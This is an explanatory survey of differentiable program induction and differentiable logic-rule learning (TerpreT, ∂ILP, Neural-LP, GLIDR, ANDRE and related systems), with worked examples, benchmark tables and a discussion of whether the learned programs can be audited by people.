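# Can differentiable program induction yield capable systems whose learned programs humans can audit?

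## How does gradient descent search for a program, and how often does it succeed?

Differentiable program induction is the use of gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, to learn a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The learned program may stay implicit in a network's weights, which are numbers with no source code to read, or it may be explicit, written in symbols such as logical rules, a circuit diagram or code. Explicit programs appeal to people who work on AI safety because it might be possible to audit them, which means examining a system to predict its behaviour, find its faults or establish that it has some property.

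Gradient descent reduces an error by making small adjustments to continuous quantities, but a program's instructions are discrete. An instruction may be ADD or MULTIPLY, with nothing in between. A differentiable interpreter gets around this by running every candidate program at once and combining their results according to adjustable weights, so the output varies smoothly with the weights. *TERPRET* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest early account of how to build one and introduces TerpreT, a small language for describing such interpreters.

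The program's open slots specify which instruction to run, which registers (numbered storage cells) supply its arguments and which register stores the result. Each slot has a list of numbers, one per option. A softmax turns each list into probabilities by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by their sum. At this stage, the program is a set of probability distributions, one per slot. Researchers call this replacement of definite choices by adjustable weights a relaxation.

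The operations have to change too. Ordinary addition takes two integers. The lifted version takes two distributions over integers, goes through every pair of values, multiplies the two probabilities and credits the product to that pair's sum. For any operation f:

P(y) = Σ P(a) · P(b), over all pairs (a, b) with f(a, b) = y

At an if-statement, the interpreter runs both branches and mixes their results according to the probability that the condition is true. Loops run for a fixed maximum number of steps. The final output is a probability distribution over answers, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability, summed over the examples.

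Suppose a one-instruction program has inputs 3 and 2 and target output 5, and the only open choice is between ADD and MULTIPLY. Each option has a number that starts at 0, so the softmax gives each a probability of 0.5. ADD yields 5 and MULTIPLY yields 6, so the output distribution puts 0.5 on 5 and 0.5 on 6, and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The gradient is −0.5 for ADD's number (its probability minus 1, because it gives the right answer) and +0.5 for MULTIPLY's. One step of descent with a step size of 1 moves the two numbers to 0.5 and −0.5, which raises ADD's probability to 0.73 and lowers the loss to 0.31. A second step takes ADD to 0.82 and the loss to 0.19. The probability never quite reaches 1, but it gets close enough for the last stage, discretisation, which produces a line of source code by keeping the most probable option in each slot and discarding the rest.

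The search can fail even at this scale. With inputs 2 and 2 and target 4, both instructions give the right answer, so the loss is zero from the start and the weights never move. More examples fix this. A subtler problem arises because the interpreter treats the inputs to each operation as independent, since tracking every dependence between them would amount to enumerating all the programs. Suppose a register holds 2 or 3 with equal probability and the program adds the register to itself. The true answer is 4 or 6, but the lifted addition puts 0.25 on 4, 0.5 on 5 and 0.25 on 6, so half the probability lands on a value that no actual program could produce. A blend of programs can therefore achieve a low loss through behaviour that none of them has, and lose that advantage when it is rounded to a single program. *DiPRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning programs that control agents,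 starts from this failure and notes that rounding a relaxed program after training can cause a drop in performance that further tuning does not repair. Its method penalises weights that stay spread across several options during training, so that little remains to round off at the end.

### Programs that never leave the network

Several well-known systems from the same period also learned algorithms by gradient descent, but didn't produce programs that people could read. A Neural Turing Machine couples a neural network, called the controller, to an external memory that it reads and writes through smooth addressing. A Neural Programmer-Interpreter is a recurrent network that repeatedly calls operations from a fixed set. Both behave like computers in some respects, but a network decides which operation comes next, so the program stays implicit in the weights. Gaunt and colleagues point out that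 an observer can understand such a program only through its executions on particular inputs.

In a shorter paper, also titled *TERPRET*, Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016) give two reasons for wanting source code instead. The first is that people can inspect, debug and modify it. The second is that programming languages make it easy to express the algorithms people tend to want, so a learner restricted to such a language may generalise better to inputs unlike its training examples. They concede that the second reason does not apply to some tasks, such as classifying images. For those tasks, the follow-up *Differentiable Programs with Neural Libraries* (2016) places neural networks between the raw data and the integers the interpreter uses.

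*A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution* (Silva, 2026) describes a more recent design that falls between the two camps. Silva trained a network to execute register-machine instructions while exposing, at every step, the operation it selected and the register it changed. On the main benchmark, the non-quantised version reproduced the reference machine exactly. Its record of execution is readable, but the network is given the program as an input, and training requires the complete correct trace. Silva states that the system is not a program synthesiser, meaning a system that writes a program to fit examples or a specification. In one ablation (an experiment that removes a component to see what it contributed), the inspectable path disappeared without direct supervision of the choice of operation.

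### One problem description, four solvers

Whether gradient descent is any good at searching for source code is an empirical matter, and the TerpreT study remains valuable because it set up a like-for-like test. A TerpreT description states what a program may look like and how it runs, and leaves open how to find one. A compiler then turns the same description into input for four solvers:

- Gradient descent works on the lifted interpreter described above.
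- Integer linear programming restates the problem as linear constraints on the weights and looks for a solution in which every weight is 0 or 1.
- Z3, an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, receives a logical formula over integers and searches systematically for values that make it true.
- Sketch, a program synthesis system, treats the program as source code with holes. It fills the holes, checks the result against the specification, and adds any counterexample to its list of examples.

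Gaunt and colleagues described four kinds of machine this way. The first two were a Turing machine, where the program is a table of rules for a head moving along a tape, and a Boolean circuit of gates and wires. The third, the "Basic Block" model, is modeled on the intermediate code inside compilers, and each of its blocks executes one instruction and then branches. The fourth, the assembly model, has the same expressive power as the Basic Block model but executes lines in order unless an instruction tells it to jump. They tested each machine on three tasks, specified by 5 to 16 input-output examples.

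The other solvers had one run per task, with a four-hour limit. Plain gradient descent ran from 20 random starting points. The optimised form added heuristics and, on most tasks, tried 120 random settings of them with 20 starts each, or 2,400 runs per task. The table shows the percentage of gradient descent runs that found a correct program and the number of seconds each other solver took. A dash means no run found a solution.

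| Task | Possible programs | Gradient, plain | Gradient, best settings | Gradient, all settings | Linear programming | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine: invert bits | 10^4 | 100% | 100% | 51% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Turing machine: prepend zero | 10^9 | 60% | 100% | 37% | 17 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Turing machine: subtract one | 10^9 | 5% | 25% | 2% | 192 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Circuit: controlled shift | 10^10 | – | – | – | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
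| Circuit: full adder | 10^13 | – | – | – | 38 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Circuit: 2-bit adder | 10^22 | – | – | – | 13,077 | 174 | 355 |
| Basic Block: array access | 10^14 | 15% | 50% | 1.1% | 98 | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| Basic Block: decrement array | 10^19 | – | 5% | 0.04% | – | – | 559 |
| Basic Block: linked-list access | 10^33 | – | – | – | – | – | 5,493 |
| Assembly: array access | 10^13 | 20% | 90% | 16% | 3.6 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
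| Assembly: decrement array | 10^20 | – | – | – | – | – | 69 |
| Assembly: linked-list access | 10^29 | – | – | – | – | – | 17 |

Sketch solved all twelve tasks, Z3 and linear programming solved eight each, and gradient descent solved six, even when a single successful run was enough to count a task as solved. Z3 found a full adder, a textbook circuit with five gates, in under two seconds, but 2,400 runs of gradient descent failed to find one. When Gaunt and colleagues allowed five times as much training, 3 of 2,400 runs succeeded on the adder and 1 of 2,400 on the controlled shift circuit.

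On the Basic Block decrement task, however, gradient descent found a program, apparently in one run out of 2,400, while Z3 and linear programming both ran out of time. The shorter paper's claim that constraint solvers won in all cases studied is therefore a little too strong for Z3, though it holds for Sketch. A thirteenth task was to merge two sorted lists in assembly code, which any first-year student can do. It has about 10^103 possible programs, and none of the four methods, including the solvers, had solved it after 40 hours.

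Gaunt and colleagues concluded only that gradient descent is inferior on tasks like theirs, which isolate pure search by providing nothing but a few clean examples. They expected machine learning to be useful where the problem involves pattern recognition, large amounts of data or hints in natural language.

### Why the search gets stuck

One test problem, designed to show what was going wrong with gradient descent, is simple enough for a person to solve at sight. K bits are arranged in a ring. The first bit is 0 and every bit must equal its neighbour, so all the bits must be 0. Linear programming, Z3 and Sketch all solve it easily.

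Gradient descent adjusts μ, the probability that a given bit is 1, and the loss falls as neighbouring bits become more likely to agree. Suppose three neighbours have μ = 0, 0.5 and 1. The left neighbour pulls the middle bit toward 0 and the right neighbour pulls it toward 1. Both pulls have size 1/0.5 = 2, so they cancel. The outer bits do not move either, because the slope of a softmax vanishes when a probability reaches 0 or 1. The gradient is therefore zero on all three bits, although the loss is far from its minimum. The same thing happens around any run of 1s that is separated from the surrounding 0s by a 0.5 at each end. Each way of placing these runs around the ring gives another point where descent halts, and Gaunt and colleagues prove that there are at least 2^((K−1)/2) such points. For K = 128 there are more than 10^19 of them, and only one correct solution.

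The proof shows that traps exist, not that training falls into them, so the researchers tested how often training succeeds. From 100 random starts, plain gradient descent succeeded every time at K = 4, 53% of the time at K = 8, 14% at K = 16, and never at K = 32 or above. With the best heuristic settings, it succeeded 70% of the time at K = 32, 80% at K = 64, and never at K = 128. The researchers call the 80% figure an anomaly caused by one lucky setting.

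The heuristics help keep the search from getting stuck. Random noise added to the gradient moves the search off points where two opposing gradients cancel exactly, and the search can still converge if the noise shrinks during training. Early in training, an entropy bonus rewards spreading weight across several options, which keeps the weights away from 0 and 1, where the gradient would vanish.

Giving the learner more parts than it needs also helps gradient descent succeed. With two gates and two wires, the minimum for building a NAND gate, there is one correct solution in a 14-dimensional space, and 36% of runs found it. With three gates and three wires, there are several correct solutions in 30 dimensions, and 60% of runs found one. Gaunt and colleagues borrow an explanation from work on neural networks, which is that in higher dimensions a point with zero gradient is more often a saddle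 point, where some direction still leads down, than a local minimum. The full adder, which runs had little or no chance of solving at its minimum size, also became easier as they added spare gates and wires. The spare parts slow down Sketch, however, because it has a larger space to search. They also make the learned program harder for a human to read, so someone has to remove the idle gates afterwards.

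They also noted that Neural Random-Access Machines, an earlier design with a neural controller, had reportedly solved problems on which their own gradient method failed. They guessed that a neural controller gives the optimiser a less constrained space to search because it can choose a different operation at every step. If they are right, the restrictions that make a learned model readable as source code are part of what makes it hard to train.

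### Letting the network invent the language

One response is to search a continuous space instead of a language that people designed. In Macfarlane and Bonnet's *Searching Latent Program Spaces* (2024), each point in that space represents a program. An encoder network turns a few input-output examples into a vector of 256 numbers, and a decoder network applies that vector to new inputs. At test time, gradient steps adjust the vector so that the decoder's outputs fit the examples better. On ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that require inferring a transformation from a few examples, this search doubled the accuracy on puzzles unlike the training data but used ten thousand times the computation. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that the search can find the best combination of operations the decoder has already learned but cannot add a new one. The larger drawback for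 an auditor is that the resulting program is a list of 256 numbers rather than code a person can read.

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, April 2026) returns to discrete instructions with a system called the Neural Language Interpreter. Its encoder outputs a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 512, and a neural executor applies them one at a time to a running state. The tokens have no preset meanings, and the encoder and executor learn together from input-output examples alone. A penalty on the number of different tokens used encourages a small set of reusable operations. A "skip" token does nothing, so short programs fit in a fixed-length sequence.

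To pass gradients through the choice of token, the system uses the Gumbel-Softmax, a softmax with random noise added to its inputs and a "temperature" that controls how close the result comes to a single choice. Training starts at a high temperature, which produces soft mixtures of tokens, and gradually lowers it. On one task, slower cooling raised accuracy from 0 over 1,000 training steps to 0.41 over 5,000 steps and 1.00 over 10,000 or more. At test time, the encoder supplies a first guess, and gradient descent refines it from at least 1,024 starting points in parallel.

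Macfarlane and colleagues tested the system on programs that differ systematically from the training set. After training on shifts of a sequence by one to five places, it handled shifts of six to ten places with 99% accuracy. After training only on shifts of seven to nine, it handled shifts of one to three with 100% accuracy. After training on single operations, it handled combinations of them with 91% accuracy. The best rival method scored 3%, 0% and 29% on these three tests. The encoder's first guess alone scored 0%, 0% and 17%, so nearly all of the gain comes from the search. Removing discreteness from either the encoder or the executor reduced accuracy on new kinds of program from 97% to 5% or less.

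These are toy sequences. On DeepCoder, a benchmark of short list-processing programs, the system was competitive with ExeDec, even though ExeDec learns from the true programs and this system does not. It did better than its continuous predecessor on longer programs and new combinations, but worse when familiar operations came in a new order. The language it learns has no conditional branches and no instructions that take a parameter, such as "add k" for any k.

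In the simplest case, people can partly read the learned programs. Macfarlane and colleagues found that token 231 shifts a sequence left by one place and token 476 by two. The system writes a shift of four as 231, 476, 231, and a shift of eight, which it never met in training, as four 231s and two 476s. Anyone who has the two definitions can check the sums. But the researchers had designed the tasks and knew that shifts were the only thing to look for, and they publish no dictionary for the DeepCoder vocabulary. A token's meaning is also stored in the executor's weights, so "231 shifts by one" describes how a neural network behaved on the inputs someone tried, and isn't guaranteed to hold for others.

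The program a human reads also differs from the one the system runs. The system could round its weights to definite tokens after the search and run those, but Macfarlane and colleagues chose to run the unrounded mixture to avoid a mismatch with what the search had optimised. The readable token sequence therefore approximates the program that produced the answer, perhaps very closely, and an audit would have to show how closely.

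The same difficulty recurs in the Neural Theorizer, which Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*. They built it to explain how one observation turns into another, and its instructions are also symbols without predefined meanings. Training pushes every intermediate state to correspond to a valid observation, which ought to help a reader because a person could look at the result of each step. Baek and colleagues introduced this constraint because the model otherwise learned shortcuts that were useless as building blocks. They measure success by whether a program inferred from one pair of observations works on another pair. This tests whether programs can be reused, but not whether a person could say what each symbol does.

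### Interpreters for a general language

The other line of work in 2026 uses a language people already know. Sheneman (2026), in *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere*, compiled an interpreter for a large subset of Scheme, including recursion and first-class functions, into a differentiable form. The compiled interpreter can run any program in that subset, taking the program as data. In the main use, the program's structure stays fixed and gradients reach only the program's numerical constants.

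The method works well for those constants. Across six small families of program, it recovered the right values in all 60 runs, while an evolutionary search did so in 27. In a larger test on sea-surface temperatures, a 17-line Scheme program for modelling El Niño had up to 611 adjustable numbers; gradient methods fitted them and a gradient-free search failed. The fitted model's three-month forecasts had a correlation of 0.90 with the record, against 0.91 for a standard hand-built reference, so the method saved effort but did not improve the forecasts. The method cannot learn a number that appears only in the condition of a branch, like the threshold in "if x is less than t", because that number receives no gradient. Such thresholds are common in the rules people write.

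Sheneman also tried the harder task of relaxing the choice of operations, as TerpreT does. Each of two slots had eight options, giving 64 combinations, and each method was tested on twelve target functions with 20 attempts at each. Gradient descent found the right pair in 10.8% of attempts and an evolutionary algorithm in 82.9%, while a single random guess succeeded 2.1% of the time. Trying all 64 combinations, which takes a laptop moments, found it every time. Gradient descent had also done worse than the other methods in TerpreT, ten years earlier.

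Sheneman used a large language model, rather than gradient descent, to choose the program's structure. The language model proposes Scheme programs, gradient descent fits the constants of each one, and the fitted programs are compared on held-out data. On artificial battery-wear data generated from a known law, two of three independent searches found the correct form of the law from a starting program that could not express it. On 117 real battery cells, the selected program had a forecast error of 0.034 on the harder test, compared with 0.057 for the best hand-written model, and the two tied on the easier test. In an influenza study, a proposed program seemed to beat a standard epidemic model because the constants had not been fitted thoroughly enough. After Sheneman fitted both more thoroughly, they had the same test error.

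In July, Sheneman (2026) described a faster version in *Differentiate the Evaluator, Not the Program*, reporting that the search over proposed programs reaches good solutions about 24 times sooner. Much of that speed comes from treating symbols and control flow as ordinary data and having only numbers carry gradients. The resulting program is in a language people can read, but the language model supplies the structure, which is the readable part, and gradient descent supplies the numbers.

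## How does differentiable logic programming learn readable rules?

Gradient descent did badly at choosing instructions for a register machine. Researchers can instead use it to learn logic programs, which consist of if-then rules whose order does not matter and have no registers or jumps. Inductive logic programming (ILP), the study of how to learn such rules from examples, dates from the early 1990s, long before anyone tried using gradient descent for it.

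An ILP problem consists of background facts, positive examples and negative examples. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, illustrate it with the even numbers. The background facts are zero(0), meaning that 0 is zero, and succ(0,1), succ(1,2) and so on, meaning that the second number comes right after the first. The positive examples are even(0), even(2), even(4), and the negative ones even(1), even(3), even(5). The learner must find rules that, combined with the background facts, entail every positive example and no negative one. Here is a solution, with "if" in place of the usual arrow:

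```
even(X)      if  zero(X)
even(X)      if  even(Y) and succ2(Y, X)
succ2(X, Y)  if  succ(X, Z) and succ(Z, Y)
```

The second rule is recursive, since it uses "even" to define "even". The third defines succ2, "two more than", a predicate (a named property or relation) that appears nowhere in the data, so the learner had to invent it. The derivation of even(4) starts with even(0), which comes from the first rule. The third rule yields succ2(0,2) and succ2(2,4), and the second then yields even(2) and, on the next pass, even(4). This procedure, called forward chaining, applies every rule to the known facts, adds the conclusions to those facts and repeats.

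A reader can prove by induction that these three lines are right for every number, including those nobody tested, but cannot audit a neural network's weights this way.

### How symbolic learners search

Metagol, a symbolic ILP system, relies on user-supplied "metarules", which fix the arrangement of the variables and leave the predicates blank, as in "P(A) if Q(B,A) and P(B)". Metagol then searches for predicates to fill the blanks. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduced Popper, which generates a complete program, tests it on the examples, and turns each failure into a constraint on later programs. For instance, if a program entails a negative example, every more general program does too, so Popper can discard them all.

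One wrong label is enough to make a strict learner reject the correct program. If someone lists 7 among the even numbers by mistake, the learner must reject the correct definition of even because it does not entail even(7). This was Evans and Grefenstette's main reason for trying gradient descent, which only has to make the total error small. The contrast has since weakened. Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025) note in *GLIDR* that researchers have extended both Metagol and Popper to tolerate noise.

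### A weight for every pair of rules

Evans and Grefenstette's system, ∂ILP, first generates all the rules it might use. A person supplies a template that sets how many predicates to invent, how many extra variables each rule may contain, whether a rule's conditions may use learned predicates, and how many steps of forward chaining to run. Every learned predicate has at most two rules, and every rule has exactly two conditions, so longer definitions must be split across more invented predicates. Rules contain only variables, not specific objects such as the number 7.

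In one small example, the task is to learn which points are connected by a chain of links. The template allows 8 candidates for the first rule and 58 for the second. ∂ILP gives a weight to each of the 8 × 58 = 464 pairs, and a softmax turns the weights into probabilities. Weighting each rule's candidates separately would take only 8 + 58 = 66 weights. Evans and Grefenstette tried that first, but training got stuck on the harder tasks because the conclusions of the two rules overwrote each other.

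Truth also becomes a number. Every fact that the language can express has a value between 0 and 1, with background facts starting at 1 and everything else at 0. Take the candidate rule "r(X,Y) if p(X,Z) and q(Z,Y)", two objects a and b, and these values partway through a run:

- p(a,a) = 1.0 and p(a,b) = 0.9
- q(a,b) = 0 and q(b,b) = 0.8

To find the value of r(a,b), the interpreter tries each object as Z and multiplies the values of the two conditions. Z = a gives 1.0 × 0 = 0, and Z = b gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It keeps the larger, 0.72. It does this for both rules in a pair, keeps the larger result, and averages the results over all pairs, weighted by their probabilities. If the pair containing our rule has probability 0.5 and no other pair supports r(a,b), the average is 0.36.

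The interpreter merges this new value with the fact's old value by the formula x + y − xy. The old value was 0, so r(a,b) becomes 0.36. A second step, with p and q unchanged, raises it to 0.36 + 0.36 − 0.13 = 0.59.

If the examples label r(a,b) true, the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.59 = 0.53. Moving all the probability to this pair would raise the value after two steps to 0.92 and cut the loss to 0.08, so gradient descent shifts weight toward the pair. If the examples labeled r(a,b) false, the loss would be −ln(1 − 0.59) = 0.89, and gradient descent would shift weight away from the pair.

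The formula counts the same evidence twice, which raises the conclusion's value from 0.72 to 0.92. Taking the maximum of the old and new values would avoid this, but Evans and Grefenstette found that it hindered gradient flow. The double counting has no effect once the facts and weights have settled at 0 or 1.

After 6,000 training steps, ∂ILP prints every rule whose probability exceeds 0.1, a threshold Evans and Grefenstette call arbitrary. On clean data, runs that don't get stuck end with all the weight on one choice for each predicate. The printed rules are then the program that ran, unlike with the Neural Language Interpreter, which ran unrounded mixtures.

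### Benchmarks and Fizz-Buzz

∂ILP found correct programs for all 20 small tasks about arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs, and Metagol for 17, each with a limit of 24 hours. Metagol failed on the other three because a recursive metarule looped forever on a cycle in the data. Evans and Grefenstette warn against giving the scores much weight, because the two systems need different kinds of template. Metagol also solves problems that ∂ILP can't fit in memory, including one about chess strategy.

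On some tasks, ∂ILP's success depended on its random starting weights. Across 200 starts per task, it succeeded every time on 11 tasks, but it learned the "even" program with succ2 in only 48.5% of runs. With a template that led it to invent "odd" instead, it succeeded in every run, so the choice of template also mattered a good deal.

The hardest tasks came from Fizz-Buzz, a children's game in which players say "Fizz" at multiples of 3 and "Buzz" at multiples of 5. ∂ILP learned Fizz from the numbers 0 to 6:

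```
target(X)    if  zero(X)
target(X)    if  target(Y) and pred1(Y, X)
pred1(X, Y)  if  succ(X, Z) and pred2(Z, Y)
pred2(X, Y)  if  succ(X, Z) and succ(Z, Y)
```

Invented predicates have no meaningful names, so a reader has to work out that pred2 means "two more" and pred1 means "three more". The reader can then easily see that the program is correct for numbers of any size. An ordinary neural network trained on the numbers from 100 to 1024 failed on those below 100.

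Only 10% of runs found the Fizz program. Evans and Grefenstette don't consider this a serious problem, because a user can run the system 100 times and keep the result with the lowest training loss. At a 10% success rate, the chance that all 100 runs fail is about 1 in 38,000. Choosing a result by its training loss would normally risk overfitting, but rules without constants cannot memorise individual numbers.

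Learning Buzz required more help, so the researchers supplied "two more" and "three more" as background facts, which ∂ILP combined into "five more". That worked in 14% of the 200 runs, though the paper's text puts the figure at 30%. The researchers left out the game's special case for numbers divisible by both 3 and 5.

### Wrong labels and handwritten digits

To test tolerance of errors, Evans and Grefenstette swapped the labels on a share of the positive and negative examples in six tasks. They measured mean squared error, where 0 is perfect and always guessing 0.5 scores 0.25. With 10% of labels wrong, the error stayed at 0.005 or below on five tasks. With 20% wrong, it stayed below 0.02 on three tasks but reached 0.08, 0.12 and 0.17 on the other three. Their claim of reasonable performance with up to 20% mislabelled data therefore holds much better for some tasks than for others.

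They also point out that if someone flips every label in the "even" task, the system learns a crisp rule for odd numbers. A clear rule is therefore not evidence that the labels it was learned from were correct.

A further test used images of handwritten digits. A separate network, trained beforehand to recognise digits and then frozen, supplied probabilities such as 0.8 for "this image is a 2" and 0.1 each for 4 and 5. ∂ILP took these as truth values and learned rules for whether the first of two digits was smaller. The researchers withheld some pairs of numbers from training, so ∂ILP might never see a 2 beside a 4. A plain neural network got worse as they withheld more pairs, while ∂ILP still performed well with 70% of the pairs missing.

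Some correct solutions were not easy to read. One defined "less than" by counting up from the number in the first image and checking whether the count reached the number in the second.

The digit recogniser was trained on labelled digits, so the system was given the meanings of its symbols. When the researchers let it learn part of the mapping between symbols and digits, it sometimes matched symbols to the wrong digits. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026), whose method groups raw data into symbols by clustering, still lists explaining handwritten digits without such leaked labels as a future goal.

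### Why memory runs out

∂ILP keeps a truth value for every fact that could be true, whether or not it is. With P two-argument predicates and C objects, there are n = P × C² + 1 possible facts, the extra one being a placeholder that is always false. For each of the K pairs of rules, the system stores two lists of n values at each of T steps. To apply a rule with one extra variable, it also has to try all C objects in that variable's place, and hold the two conditions and their product each time. The total is

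numbers stored = n × K × (2T + 3C)

The small task with 464 pairs has two predicates, four objects and three steps, so n is 33 and the total is 275,616. With 100 objects and the same rules, n rises to 20,001 and the total to 2.8 billion, or about 11 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Since n grows with the square of C and the last bracket grows with C, doubling the number of objects multiplies memory by about eight when C is large.

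A third argument would make n grow with the cube of C. The same task with 100 objects would then need over a terabyte, even without counting the additional rules that a third argument makes possible. Evans and Grefenstette therefore allowed at most two arguments.

Choosing a good template to keep K small can amount to solving part of the problem by hand. An automatic search through templates worked only with a massive amount of computation.

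### Chains of relations

Knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, are far too large for ∂ILP. Freebase15k-237, a standard benchmark drawn from an online database, has 14,541 entities and 237 relations. A single two-argument predicate over those entities has 211 million possible facts.

Neural-LP, which Yang, Yang and Cohen introduced in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017), restricts rules to chains, such as "grandparent(X,Y) if parent(X,Z) and parent(Z,Y)". Each relation becomes a table of 0s and 1s, with a 1 wherever the graph contains the link, and following a chain means multiplying tables. If Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cal's, the calculation starts with a 1 for Ann and a 0 for everyone else. Multiplying by the "parent" table moves the 1 to Bob, and multiplying again moves it to Cal, so Cal is Ann's grandchild. The tables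 are mostly zeros, which the computer can skip.

Three-step chains over 237 relations allow 13.3 million rules. *DegreEmbed* (2021) explains that Neural-LP avoids listing them by weighting the relations separately at each step. A given query then needs only 3 × 237 = 711 weights.

Weighting each step separately makes the rules harder to recover. Suppose the data support two rules, "mother's mother" and "father's father". The natural weights are 0.5 for mother and 0.5 for father at both steps. Multiplying the weights along each chain gives 0.25 for each of the two correct chains, but also for "mother's father" and "father's mother". A person reading rules off these weights would find two false rules with the same confidence as the two true ones.

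*DRUM* (2019), by Sadeghian and colleagues, keeps the chain-shaped rules but changes how the system learns rules of different lengths. Neither method can invent predicates or run recursive rules as ∂ILP does.

### GLIDR's branching rules

GLIDR, Johnson and colleagues' system, allows rules whose variables connect in branches and loops. A rule with four variables has six pairs, and each pair can be linked by one relation or none. For each variable, the system keeps a score for every entity that might fill it. It passes back and forth through the rule several times, and each condition lowers the scores of entities that don't fit.

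This is exact for rules without loops. In a rule with a loop, each condition can look satisfiable on its own even though no single assignment satisfies them all. GLIDR may then accept a case that the rule, read literally, excludes.

The table gives the percentage of test questions for which each method ranked the right entity among its top ten. ConvE and RotatE are embedding methods, which learn a list of numbers for each entity and produce no rules.

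| Method | Family | Kinships | UMLS (medical terms) | Freebase15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities / relations | 3,007 / 12 | 104 / 25 | 135 / 46 | 14,541 / 237 |
| ConvE | – | 98.0 | 99.0 | 49.0 |
| RotatE | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 53.3 |
| Neural-LP | 98.5 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 36.2 |
| DRUM | 99.0 | 91.0 | 97.0 | 51.6 |
| GLIDR, trained weights | 95.6 | 93.1 | 95.2 | 35.6 |
| GLIDR, extracted rules | 72.4 | 78.3 | 87.0 | – |

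On the largest graph, DRUM came close to the embedding methods, and GLIDR's more expressive rules brought no gain. Johnson and colleagues emphasise a different score, the share of questions where the right answer ranked first. By that measure, GLIDR beat the other rule learners on the three smaller graphs. That lead is doubtful because, in the same results table, GLIDR's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank) is lower than its share of first places on all three. Under the standard definitions this can't happen, since every first place counts as 1 in the average.

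The last two rows matter most to an auditor. The scores for Neural-LP, DRUM and the first GLIDR row are for weighted mixtures, which no one can read as rules. Turning GLIDR's mixtures into definite rules lowered its scores by between 8 and 23 percentage points. Even then, the system answers by a weighted vote of eight rules per relation.

Reading the rules can still reveal errors. Under one extracted rule, X is Y's niece if X is the niece of some third person, Y is X's aunt or uncle, and Y is that person's brother. Johnson and colleagues immediately saw that the rule misses every case where Y is an aunt, because the last condition requires Y to be a man. They traced the flaw to weights split between "aunt" and "uncle".

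GLIDR also tolerates noise well. It lost little accuracy on the three smaller graphs until more than half of the links carried the wrong relation. But it has to test every candidate answer separately, and ranking the answers for Freebase15k-237 took about 40 hours on four A100 processors.

### Doing without templates, and without retraining

*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) drops the rule templates. For each available condition, it learns whether to include the condition, include its negation, or leave it out. It also replaces multiplication as the way to compute "and". Under multiplication, five conditions that are each 0.8 true give 0.33, and the signal fades as rules get longer. ANDRE instead takes a weighted average that leans heavily toward the smallest value, so the result stays near 0.8.

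ANDRE's average accuracy was between 90% and 94% on artificial data with 20 to 2,000 examples and rules of up to three alternatives, each with two or three conditions. DFORL, an earlier differentiable learner, scored between 70% and 85%. With 5% to 45% of labels wrong, ANDRE's averages fell to between 71% and 75%, and it recovered the true rules in 9 of 14 settings.

ANDRE also solved all ten classic ILP tasks in its test, as DFORL did, though the ten leave out Fizz and Buzz. The comparison table lists ∂ILP as failing completely on "even", which Evans and Grefenstette report it solved, so ANDRE's advantage over ∂ILP there means little. On UMLS, ANDRE's mean reciprocal rank was 0.77, against 0.75 for DFORL and 0.67 for Neural-LP. Johnson and colleagues list Neural-LP at 0.48 on a dataset of the same name, which suggests that the set-ups differ too much to compare scores between the two papers.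 Sharifi and colleagues' main comparisons include neither a symbolic learner nor a black-box model. They acknowledge that ANDRE suits shallow rules and needs the relational data flattened into a table first.

All of these systems start from scratch on each new problem. Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, trained one network, the Neural Rule Inducer, on random Boolean formulas and applied it to new data without retraining. The network describes each feature by statistics, such as how often the feature is true among the positive examples, so the feature's name and subject don't matter. The training problems had 6 to 12 true-or-false features, 24 to 48 examples, and rules with up to six alternatives of up to four conditions. The drawback is that the rules no longer mention relations between objects. For example, the rule it produced for diabetes was "glucose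 above the median and age above the median".

Across 14 public datasets, the Neural Rule Inducer averaged 69.7% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for RIPPER, a classical rule learner, and 79.8% for a decision tree. The black-box method XGBoost averaged 82.2%, and an additive model called EBM had the highest average, 82.7%. These other methods had the advantage of being trained on each dataset, unlike the Neural Rule Inducer. The Neural Rule Inducer was the most accurate method on diabetes, at 68.0%, but did very badly on a dataset of car ratings, at 51.2% against 94.2% for the best method. In a separate test with 30% of labels flipped, it kept 87.4% accuracy, while RIPPER fell to 70.3%.

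Phua also checked whether the network found the true rule or a different one that predicted well. When the true rule had a single condition, the network recovered an exact logical equivalent 99.5% of the time. When it had four alternatives of three conditions each, the network did so 24.0% of the time, although prediction accuracy stayed between 85% and 100% across the whole test. Someone auditing a rule learned in the second case would usually be reading one that predicts well but isn't equivalent to the rule that generated the data.

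A learned rule's length partly indicates whether it will generalise. In *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou (2026) asked language models to find logical formulas that explained labels in several small artificial worlds, then tested the successful formulas on new worlds. Compact formulas generalised far better than long ones, which tended to patch together special cases. Short rules are therefore useful for generalisation as well as readability.

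### The largest rule set

GLIDR's rule set for Freebase15k-237 is the largest of those whose size can be calculated from these systems' reported settings. It has eight rules for each of 237 relations, or 1,896 in total, with up to six conditions in each rule. A reader could take them one relation at a time, since GLIDR checks every condition against stored facts and never against another rule's conclusions. But Johnson and colleagues report no score for the readable version of this set. Its weighted form ranked the right answer in the top ten for 35.6% of questions.

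## Are networks of logic gates readable, or only checkable by machine?

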